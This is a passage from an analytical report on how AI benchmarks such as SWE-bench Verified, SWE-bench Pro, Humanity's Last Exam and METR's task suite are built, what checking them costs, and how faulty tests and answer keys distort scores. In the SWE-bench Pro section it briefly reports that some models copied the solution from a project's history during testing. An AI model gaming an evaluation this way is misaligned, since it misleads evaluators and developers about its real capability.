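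That left about 539 samples, of which OpenAI kept 500. It included as many as possible that reviewers expected to take a developer more than an hour, but there were only 45 of these. Reviewers expected another 196 to take less than 15 minutes.

The worst-label rule rejects many good samples if reviewers often disagree. Suppose each reviewer rejects 32% of samples. The rule would then reject 32% if the three reviewers always agreed, but 1 − 0.68³, or about 69%, if they judged independently. The actual share was close to 69%. OpenAI acknowledged that the rule was probably too strict, but accepted losing some good samples to have more confidence in the rest.

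GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Both figures are for the best of several open-source scaffolds, which are programs that give a model tools and run it step by step. Part of the rise came from the new set having a smaller share of tasks that would take over an hour. But OpenAI also found higher scores among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that removing unfair tasks contributed to the rise.

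Judging by these figures, at least some of the rejected samples were solvable. If the 500 are typical of the samples that passed, GPT-4o must have solved about 8% of the rejected ones to average 16% overall, a much lower rate than on the samples that passed.

### What the checking cost

OpenAI has not published a budget. The usual figure comes from Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, who estimate 2,265 engineer-hours and a cost of more than $170,000. They assume that four people spent 20 minutes each on every sample at $75 an hour:

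1,699 samples × 4 people × ⅓ hour = 2,265 hours

2,265 hours × $75 = about $170,000

That comes to $100 for each sample checked and $340 for each of the 500 kept. Both figures are based on an assumed hourly rate, so they are not evidence of what OpenAI paid.

The number of people is also doubtful. Oliva and colleagues count three labellers and a moderator who settled disagreements, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention a moderator, and using the worst label would leave a moderator little to settle. However, 20 minutes may be too short. When Oliva and colleagues labelled similar tasks themselves, each took 20 to 40 minutes, and their total hours give an average of 31.5 minutes per review. The table shows how much the estimated cost changes with these assumptions, at a fixed rate of $75 an hour.

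| Assumption | Hours | Total | Per sample checked | Per sample kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four people, 20 minutes (Oliva and colleagues) | 2,265 | $170,000 | $100 | $340 |
| Three people, 20 minutes | 1,699 | $127,000 | $75 | $255 |
| Three people, 31.5 minutes | 2,676 | $201,000 | $118 | $401 |
| Three people, 40 minutes | 3,398 | $255,000 | $150 | $510 |

All four rows leave out recruitment, training, OpenAI's staff time, and the new grading software that OpenAI built with SWE-bench's authors, so the full cost was probably higher. Even so, $255 to $510 per item is less than the estimates above for a FrontierMath problem, and the range includes Soohak's average. The items are also much easier, since most would take a developer less than an hour.

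The length of the campaign is not public. If the 93 developers shared the 2,265 hours equally, each worked about 24 hours. The labelling could therefore have taken a week or two, and finding and training the developers may well have taken longer.

### A second team's attempt

Oliva and colleagues tried to repeat the procedure on tasks from SWE-Gym, a similar collection that nobody had checked. Their seven labellers were software-engineering researchers, each with at least three years of professional experience. They spent a week studying OpenAI's published labels and agreeing on how to apply the criteria. Over the next seven weeks they labelled 840 samples in about 882 person-hours, with two people labelling each sample. At $75 an hour, that is about $66,000, or $79 per sample.

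They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. It compares how often labellers disagree (D₀) with how often they would disagree by chance (Dₑ):

α = 1 − D₀ / Dₑ

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often treat about 0.67 as the lowest acceptable value. The team calculated alpha every week, and it never reached 0.67. It ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for the clarity of issues and from just below 0 to 0.39 for the quality of tests. The team had merged the four grades into two, acceptable and unacceptable, before calculating these scores, so they don't reflect disagreements over whether a sample deserved a 2 or a 3.

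Agreement among OpenAI's developers was no better. Using the published labels, Oliva and colleagues calculated an alpha of 0.41 for tests and between 0.2 and 0.25 for issues. None of the three reviewers for each of the 500 tasks objected to it, but with agreement this low, that doesn't mean they shared a view of what makes a task fair.

Unfamiliar code seems to be much of the reason. Labellers needed up to two hours to get used to each new project. They agreed least about tests in a week spent on a project whose subject they didn't know well, and more in the first week, when many samples came from a project they had already discussed in detail. Oliva and colleagues concluded that checking at this scale is impractical without developers who actively work on each project. Such developers are much scarcer than competent Python programmers, and $75 an hour might not attract them. All the labellers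 also reported burnout. The team gave up on manual checking and built an automated tool, described in the later discussion of cheaper sources.

### What the reviewers missed

SWE-bench Verified became a standard part of new model announcements. By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI then audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, to find out whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

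They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or 82:

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on one way of writing the solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

In a task from Pylint, a program that checks code for errors, the tests call a function named "get_annotation". The issue doesn't mention that name, so a correct solution that gives the function a different name fails. In a task from SymPy, the human fix resolved three separate issues, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

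These are the same kinds of fault as in the scikit-learn example, which OpenAI had used in 2024 to explain why checking was necessary. All three reviewers had still judged the issue and tests acceptable for each of the 82 tasks. In an interview for Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, Mia Glaese of OpenAI defended using three reviewers and said perhaps there should have been more. Her colleague Olivia Watkins explained that a fault is much easier to find when the reviewer can look at a capable model's best attempt. Few such attempts existed in 2024. FrontierMath's errors were also found only after models had become good at the problems.

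OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, 82 of the 138 were faulty, so at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best model was already within three points of that. The estimated labelling cost rises from $340 to $406 per task if we count only the 418 tasks without a known fault.

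People outside OpenAI had expected fewer errors. Before the audit, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* put the error rate at 5–10%, or 25 to 50 tasks. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". According to a second-hand account in Latent Space, SWE-bench's creators still placed the ceiling at 87–95% when OpenAI announced its decision, which would mean 25 to 65 unsolvable tasks. They could be right if some of the 82 tasks are very hard rather than impossible, which OpenAI's description allows.

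Tests can also be too lenient. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a study in which maintainers reviewed AI-written solutions that had passed the tests. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates that the maintainers would have rejected about half of them, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. The AI systems had no chance to revise their work in response to criticism, as a human programmer would, so the result doesn't show that they couldn't do better, but it does show that many solutions that pass the tests aren't ready to merge. OpenAI's reviewers in 2024 could report a test that was easy to cheat, but the main question they answered about the tests was whether the tests rejected good solutions.

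### Contamination from public code

The other fault that OpenAI reported in February 2026 arises because the tasks come from public projects. Anyone can download Django or scikit-learn with its full history, and AI companies train models on such code. Builders who write their own items can add a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find the test in their training data and remove it. As Glaese pointed out, the original projects contain no such marker, so filtering out copies of the benchmark leaves the issues and repairs in the training data.

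OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, depended on a setting called "edit_only" that the issue did not require. In its written reasoning, the model correctly recalled that Django had probably added such a setting around version 4.1, and it predicted that the hidden tests would check for new behaviour.

To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, GPT-5 had the description, tests and human-written fix, and 15 turns to elicit any knowledge of the task from the other model. Another model rated the answers. In the strongest cases, a further check confirmed that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

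All three models reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that the fix had added from a fragment of a description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced the central change from only a task's ID.

OpenAI published selected examples and did not say how many tasks were affected. It reports evidence that models do better on tasks they have seen, but does not estimate the size of the effect, so readers cannot correct the scores for it. The interviewing method also detects only what a model can recite, and a model may have learned something useful from a repair without being able to quote it.

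Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse. Some tests require a function name that a programmer couldn't guess without seeing the human repair, but a model that remembers the repair can pass them. Suppose that a model solves 400 of the 500 tasks, including 31 of the 82 faulty ones. It has solved 369 of the other 418 and has 49 left. If its successor solves ten more tasks, the gain could come from better programming or better memory. Watkins thought it quite possible that scores had already reached the level an uncontaminated model could achieve.

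Models can also find the answer during the test, because a copy of a project may include its later history, which contains the human fix. Epoch AI therefore deletes everything after the date of the issue and cuts off network access. It also leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its computers. For similar reasons, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on only 477 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on only 489. Free tasks still need maintenance, because old software depends on other old software that may stop working.

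OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on 23 February 2026, 18 months after releasing the benchmark. The benchmark had probably stopped distinguishing the leading models well before that, since they had all scored between 75% and 81% over the previous six months. Its useful life was therefore 12 to 18 months, similar to that of FrontierMath's Tier 4.

### SWE-bench Pro

In the same announcement, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI. SWE-bench Pro's tasks also come from the histories of software projects, but they are longer and more varied, and 731 of them are public. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, adopted the benchmark too. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that its staff had to repair parts of the testing software before using it.

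Scale AI tried to prevent contamination by using code under strong copyleft licences for the public and holdout tasks. These licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms, which presumably discourages AI companies from training on the code. A third set of tasks uses private code from start-ups. The approach seemed to help, as OpenAI's questioning method turned up fewer and milder signs of contamination than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete repair.

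Models initially scored much lower on the new tasks. Scale Labs reports that GPT-5 scored 23.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 23.1%, while most top models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Eight months later, the best score on the new tasks was 80.3%.

The rise looks faster than it was because the two scores come from different scaffolds. According to the website Wombatech, Claude Fable 5 got the 80.3% with Anthropic's own scaffold. In June 2026, the best score on Scale AI's leaderboard, which uses a standard scaffold for most models, was 59.1%, by GPT-5.4. The models also differ, so the 21-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the scaffold alone, but that effect can be large. On an easier subset of the original SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold.

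In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter looked at the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, before a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming a view from the description, the tests and the human-written fix before looking at the filter's analysis.

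| Method | Tasks judged broken | Share of 731 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents and a researcher | 200 | 27.4% |
| Five engineers per task | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI estimated from these results that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. Many faults were familiar, such as tests that require details missing from the description. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions ask for one space but whose hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

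The filter made the human review much cheaper. Having five engineers review each of 286 tasks takes 1,430 reviews, which would cost about $36,000 at Oliva and colleagues' figures of 20 minutes per review and $75 an hour. Reviewing all 731 tasks the same way would cost about $91,000. OpenAI observed that models can now help find faults that were previously too expensive to look for.

If the engineers are right that 249 tasks are broken, only 482, or 65.9%, are sound. The leading system's score of 80.3% means it solved 587 tasks, so at least 105 of those must be broken. If the lower count of 200 is right, at least 56 must be. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little and accept incomplete solutions. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, which is too few to account for all 105. In the other cases, the system may have guessed what the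 tests required or found the answer somewhere.

There is some evidence of the latter. In mid-June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-bench Pro with a different test in its index of coding systems, because some models were copying the solution from a project's history. The order of the leading systems changed as a result. OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests in the index.

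By February 2026, Scale AI had removed some outdated tests from its *SWE-Bench Pro*, including tests that passed only if the year was 2025, and others that it had included by mistake, according to the benchmark's change log. These repairs didn't prevent the result of OpenAI's audit five months later.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation about five months after making it and did not name another benchmark. Instead, it asked for new ones written by experienced developers specifically for testing models. That would bring back the writing costs that SWE-bench had avoided. The tasks would also still need thorough checking, as the errors in FrontierMath showed.

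## GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam: science questions from experts

Specialists wrote the questions for GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), two tests of advanced scientific knowledge. GPQA's builders, who released it in late 2023, relied on people to judge both whether a question was hard and whether its answer was right. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which released HLE in January 2025, used AI models to screen questions for difficulty, and human reviewers had little time to check the answers.

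### GPQA's two groups of checkers

GPQA is short for "graduate-level Google-proof Q&A". A question is Google-proof if a capable person can't answer it just by searching the web. Rein and colleagues built the test by paying specialists to write questions. Other specialists in the same field then answered them, and experts from different fields tried them with web access.

The first group tests whether the question has a clear answer that matches the key. The second tests whether it takes specialist knowledge to find that answer. Neither result means much without the other:

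| Specialists in the field | Outside experts with the web | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with the key | Fail | The question is sound and needs specialist knowledge |
| Agree with the key | Succeed | The question is sound but too easy |
| Disagree with the key | Fail | The key is wrong, the wording is unclear, or the question is extremely hard |
| Disagree with the key | Succeed | The specialists slipped, or the key repeats a common claim from the web |

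Outsiders fail both hard questions and broken ones, so builders can't tell the two apart from outsiders' results alone. Specialists' answers help distinguish them, but imperfectly, because a specialist who guesses among four options will match a wrong answer key a quarter of the time, and two specialists may share the same misconception.

Later accounts of GPQA don't give its budget or rates of pay. Its cost per question is therefore unknown, but each question requires work from at least three experts.

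### An open call with prizes

Scale AI's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024) invited submissions on 16 September 2024 and set a deadline of 1 November. It strongly encouraged writers to have at least five years of experience in a technical job or to be PhD students or above, because undergraduates' questions had tended to be too easy for the models. The 50 best questions would earn $5,000 each and the next 500 would earn $500 each, for a total of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

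Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed to Humanity's Last Exam. The first scores appeared in January 2025, about four months after the organisers announced prizes for questions. The lead time was somewhat longer, because they had already received some questions before the announcement.

The prize pool averages $200 per question across the 2,500 in the current public set, less than half of Soohak's average. At most 550 questions won a prize, so at least 78% of the public set earned no prize money. The organisers have not disclosed what they spent on staff, reviewers and model usage. In *EternalMath*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite the number of contributors as a reason tests like HLE are expensive to produce and slow to update. HLE's questions still cost less and arrived faster than FrontierMath's, though much of the checking came after release.

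Before submitting a question to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), its writer had to test it on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, one model could answer correctly, since that might be a lucky guess. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

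Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then gave each question one to three reviews, mainly to help its author make it precise and easy to grade. In a second round, organisers and trained reviewers chose the final set. Scale AI reports that the set had 3,000 questions at first release. Later cleaning reduced it to 2,500.

Reviewers did not have to verify an author's full solution if that would take more than five minutes. This made it possible to review 13,000 questions, but five minutes is very little for a question that needs graduate-level knowledge. Having two specialists each spend an hour on each question in the final set, without seeing the key, would have cost $375,000 at $75 an hour, the rate assumed above for SWE-bench Verified. That is three quarters of the prize pool. The organisers would also have had to find those specialists in more than a hundred subjects.

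### How the filter collects wrong answers

HLE's filter is more likely to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked as failing it. FrontierMath's reward for defeating o4-mini has the same flaw. The size of the effect depends on how many of the sound questions the models can answer.

Let e be the share of drafts with a wrong key, and let p be the share of sound drafts that the models answer correctly. If a wrong key always defeats the models, the share of wrong keys among the questions that pass is:

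e / [e + (1 − e)(1 − p)]

Suppose that 5% of drafts have a wrong key:

| Sound drafts the models can answer | Wrong keys among questions that pass |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 95% | 51% |

The question writers are equally careful in every row. Only the models improve, and the filter ends up removing so many sound questions that half of those left are faulty. A builder who uses the same filter with stronger models therefore needs better human checking to keep the error rate from rising.

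About 19% of HLE attempts passed. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answer keys and all of those passed, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers. This estimate is rough because the attempts include multiple versions of some questions.

Repeatedly editing a question until the models fail can also introduce errors, because the models may fail only because an edit accidentally made the question ambiguous. Some authors also looked for subjects on which the models' sources were unreliable. On a web forum, the contributor sweenesm described writing a question about a field where researchers had corrected false ideas in the earlier literature. The organisers didn't select that question, but sweenesm thought others might have used the same strategy. This is a legitimate way to test whether a model knows the current evidence, but the outdated papers may also mislead a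 reviewer who has only five minutes.

GPQA's outside experts also let through questions with wrong answer keys, because their answers to those questions were marked wrong and the questions looked difficult. But in GPQA, specialists then had to answer each question themselves.

The filter also affects the first scores. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. All four had been used to select the questions, so their scores were low by design, and Phan and colleagues attribute the correct answers they still gave to randomness. The highest score was 13.4%, by o3-mini on the text-only questions. The questions had not been screened against o3-mini's answers, so its lead over the others can't be attributed entirely to greater ability. Phan and colleagues also warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

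### Audits of the answers

The organisers began looking for errors soon after release. They paid for reports of serious mistakes until 21 March 2025 and recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample of questions in full. They also removed questions that models could easily answer with a web search.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for scientific research, published an audit of the exam's chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered 321 text-only questions. An AI agent searched the scientific literature for evidence on each answer, and independent specialists also took part. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology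 answers are wrong* puts the contradicted share at 29%, or about 93 questions, and reports that FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions.

The organisers responded with an expert review of questions in biology, chemistry and health. The reviewers disagreed with about 18% of the answers. If one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question, the figure would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's. Several reviewers considered each question, and its author could reply. Phan and colleagues report that this sometimes changed the outcome, for example when one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that the others had missed.

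That is a good reason not to treat every objection as an error. Their other explanations are less reassuring. Some answers come from a contributor's own experiments and are hard to verify from published work, so if a model disagrees, outsiders have no good way to tell which is right. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, even though none is strictly correct.

The organisers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4%, or about 385 questions, across the whole public set. They audited 200 questions, removed or revised others with similar problems, and then audited a fresh sample of 200. With a sample of that size, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 20%. *Nature* published the test in January 2026 (University of Sydney, 2026).

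The largest revision came a month later from Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and the author's explanation. Several models then made eight attempts at it, and Alibaba's experts made the final decision. If a question looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, and the experts chose between them or combined them.

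Zhai and colleagues left 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed the remaining 689 as uncertain. Only 27% of the test passed as originally written, but the other 73% did not necessarily have wrong answers. Some revisions may have corrected only the question author's explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. The team revised questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can settle disputes more objectively.

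The change in models' scores is a better guide to how many errors mattered. Across eight models, accuracy was 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised test. On questions where the original wording or answer was wrong, it rose by 30 to 40 points. If all the improvement came from those questions, they made up about 18% to 33% of the questions compared. That range overlaps with FutureHouse's result and the upper part of the organisers' estimate.

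Wrong keys also distort HLE's measurement of models' confidence, because a model that is confident and correct looks overconfident when the key is wrong. Phan and colleagues had the models rate their confidence in each answer and found that all of them were badly overconfident. Zhai and colleagues found a strong association between a model's confidence and errors in the question or key, so the original test probably overstated the models' overconfidence.

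### The physics re-grading of September 2026

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), at Yale University and the trading firm Jump Trading, asked physicists to find out why leading models were still failing physics tests. Their paper, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, examined text-only questions from six benchmarks. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics consist mostly of exercises and exam problems. Specialists wrote HLE's physics questions, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt.

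For the first three and HLE, they ran GPT-5.6 Sol and sent the physicists only the questions on which every attempt was marked wrong. The model had up to five attempts at each question in HLE and PHYBench, and one in the other two. The physicists classified each failure as a benchmark error (a faulty question or answer key), a grader error (the software rejected a correct answer) or a real mistake by the model. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the physicists checked questions regardless of how the model had done.

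| Benchmark | Questions covered | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | GPT-5.6 Sol, before and after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% → 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% → 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% → 92.1% |
| HLE physics | 202 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% → 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0% → 87.2% |
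| CritPt | 56 | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3% → 87.5% |

Benchmark errors account for 194 of the 308 error cases, or 63%. This total combines two kinds of audit. For the four benchmarks where the physicists reviewed only failures, 57% of the cases were due to benchmark errors, 38% to graders, and 5% to the model.

Many grader errors were trivial. PHYBench's software gave no credit for a tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key listed the same quantity in the form (√6/18)P. Better software can fix such errors cheaply, but correcting a faulty question requires a specialist.

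One HLE question asks for the ratio of 1 − cos θ₁₄ to 1 − cos θ₃₄, where each θ is the angle between a pair of stars. The answer key gave −√2, but the ratio cannot be negative because a cosine is never greater than 1. The correct answer, which the model gave, is 2 − √2. The question's author had derived the right expression but made an arithmetic mistake in the last line. A reviewer could have ruled out the key in well under five minutes without solving the problem.

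At least 86 of HLE's 202 text-only physics questions (43%) were faulty, about the same share as Epoch AI corrected or removed in FrontierMath. In the three tests drawn mostly from existing exercises, the share was 13% to 26%. HLE's higher rate would be expected if selecting questions that models fail also selects faulty ones, but its questions are also newer and less widely used, so readers have had fewer chances to correct them. The true rates may be higher, because the physicists didn't check questions that the model had passed.

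The audit depended on difficult judgements. Two reviewers looked at 84 of the 98 HLE failures and disagreed on 24, which a third reviewer settled. In 13 of those cases, they disagreed about whether the benchmark or the model was wrong. Even if the third reviewer had wrongly cleared the model in all 13, the model's mistakes would rise only from 8 to 21. A shared bias is harder to rule out, because the reviewers saw a preliminary assessment written by an AI.

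Ansari and colleagues removed HLE's 86 faulty questions and retested the models on the other 116. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but removing the questions could account for the whole rise. If the model had earned nothing on them, deleting them would have raised its score to 82% without any better answers. The new score is a fairer estimate of how the model does on sound questions, but it is probably too high, because only questions that this model had failed could be removed. This selection may also explain why its lead over Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.3 points to 3.

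CritPt is the most puzzling case, given how much expert time and review went into each challenge. The official answers are secret, so Ansari and colleagues' experts worked out their own for 56 of the 70 challenges. With the original wording, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% against those answers, while Artificial Analysis had reported 32.3% on the full set. The 14 missing challenges can't explain the gap, because the model would have scored 66% overall even if it had failed them all.

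Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation. The official grader may reject correct answers, or some official answers may be wrong. The model may also have had better tools in their test. Some of their experts may have made the same mistakes as the model, since only one person reviewed each challenge and could use AI for help. Anthropic obtained its own corrections to 31 problem statements and measured 88.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, which makes the low official scores harder to accept. But nobody outside the CritPt team can determine what caused the gap while the answers remain secret.

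### How long the two tests lasted

In May 2026 Epoch AI described GPQA as clearly saturated after "remarkable staying power". That puts its useful life at no more than 30 months, and more likely about two years, because the leading models' scores converge before anyone declares a test saturated. Either is longer than the 12 to 18 months for SWE-bench Verified. One advantage was that GPQA's difficulty check used people and did not deliberately remove questions that models of the time could answer, so the test had a better chance of separating those models from the start.

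The best text-only score on HLE rose steadily from 13.4% in early 2025 to 61.4% by September 2026. Phan and colleagues had thought models might plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, and models did so less than nine months after that at the latest. After about 20 months, the test still appears to have 39 points of headroom, but the audits imply that it has much less.

If models get no credit for faulty questions, the organisers' 15.4% disagreement rate implies a ceiling of about 85% and headroom of 23 points. If a quarter of the questions are faulty, which is near the middle of the range implied by Zhai and colleagues' scores, the ceiling is 75% and the headroom is 14 points. Applying the 43% found in physics to the whole benchmark would put the ceiling at 57%, below the best model's score. So either physics is worse than the other subjects or models are matching some wrong answer keys, perhaps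 by making the same mistakes as the question writers or by memorising the published answers.

Once models approach the ceiling, the organisers plan to move researchers to HLE-Rolling, a version they will regularly correct and extend. To know when to switch, they need a better estimate of the ceiling, which requires the full expert checking that the five-minute rule allowed reviewers to skip. The organisers also have a second private set, chosen from thousands of late submissions.

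## Long software tasks: METR's suite and MirrorCode

Humanity's Last Exam cut short the human checking of its science questions and still published a score, but a test that reports a time horizon needs a human time for every task, because that is its unit of measurement. Either someone is timed doing the task, or the builder estimates how long it would take. METR measured human times for most tasks in its original software suite, but relied more on estimates as it added longer tasks. MirrorCode, a newer test that Epoch AI and METR developed, has only estimates.

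### The price of a longer task

The cost of timing people on a task rises in proportion to its length. A successful attempt at a 16-hour task takes about 16 paid hours, and several people have to try it because some work much faster than others. Failed attempts also cost money but don't produce a completion time.

The illustrative figures below are for ten tasks with three successful attempts each, priced at the $75 an hour assumed above for SWE-bench Verified. The fourth column assumes that half of all attempts fail and that failed attempts take as long as successful ones.

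| Length of each task | Paid hours, no failures | Cost, no failures | Cost if half fail | Shortest possible wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 | $2,250 | $4,500 | 1 hour |
| 8 hours | 240 | $18,000 | $36,000 | 1 working day |
| 16 hours | 480 | $36,000 | $72,000 | 2 working days |
| 167 hours | 5,010 | $376,000 | $752,000 | 1 working month |

Going from 16 to 32 hours takes twice as many additional paid hours as going from 8 to 16, though each is one doubling of the time horizon. Extra staff can't shorten a single attempt, so a baseline for a month-long task takes at least a month.

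### METR's tasks and the people who timed them

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's original suite of 170 tasks, which came from three sources. The largest source, HCAST, supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that take people between one minute and 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the model has to work out from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.

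Another seven tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, each with an eight-hour time limit. METR wrote the remaining 66, which are single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. METR needed these to measure models as weak as GPT-2, which failed every longer task.

For HCAST, METR hired professionals who averaged about five years' experience. They worked in the same computer environment as the models, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR paid them bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. A task's official length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would.

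The suite draws on more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Nearly all of that time went into 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, which averaged about 4.5 hours each, and only 286 of them succeeded. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the paper's authors said that METR had spent over $150,000 on these baselines, plus additional money on task bounties and infrastructure. That works out to at least $59 per hour and about $520 per successful attempt, if the money and the hours cover the same work. The author said METR had made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable, because good tasks were so expensive to create.

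The bias in the measured times grows with task length. METR paid people for up to eight hours per task and counted only successes. As the HCAST contributor pointed out, a task that takes anywhere from 1 to 10 hours would therefore get about the same rating as one that takes anywhere from 1 to 100. On many of the longer tasks, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, and Kwa and colleagues expect their ratings to be too low. But they don't treat every failure as evidence of difficulty, because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on to a task where they could earn more.

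Another problem is that unfamiliarity with the code pushes the ratings up. On five real tasks from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. A 16-hour task in METR's suite is therefore one that takes 16 hours for a skilled person who is new to it.

METR had no usable baseline for 21 tasks and estimated their lengths. One was the contributor's task. Nobody had completed it under test conditions, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited, and both earned more if the number was higher. The contributor believed the tester had been honest, but METR's data listed the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

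These estimates made little difference in 2025. The trend hardly changed when the contributor repeated the analysis without any of them, perhaps because most of the estimated tasks were so hard that no model ever solved them. The contributor warned that the estimates might matter more for the next year's models.

### From successes and failures to a time horizon

METR runs each model several times on every task and counts each run as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. It then fits a curve for the probability p that a model succeeds at a task:

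p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and β is 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. The curve then predicts that the model succeeds on 77% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 23% of attempts at 16-hour tasks. Its predicted success rate reaches 80% only on tasks of about 48 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. This gap is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

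If every task took people twice as long as METR estimates, h would double with no change in the model's performance. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with uncertain human times and found that accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because most such errors affect old and new models alike.

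The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

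Fitting the curve also requires tasks that the model fails. If a model completes nearly every task in the suite, many values of h fit its results about equally well, and only longer tasks can narrow the range.

### The ceiling in 2026
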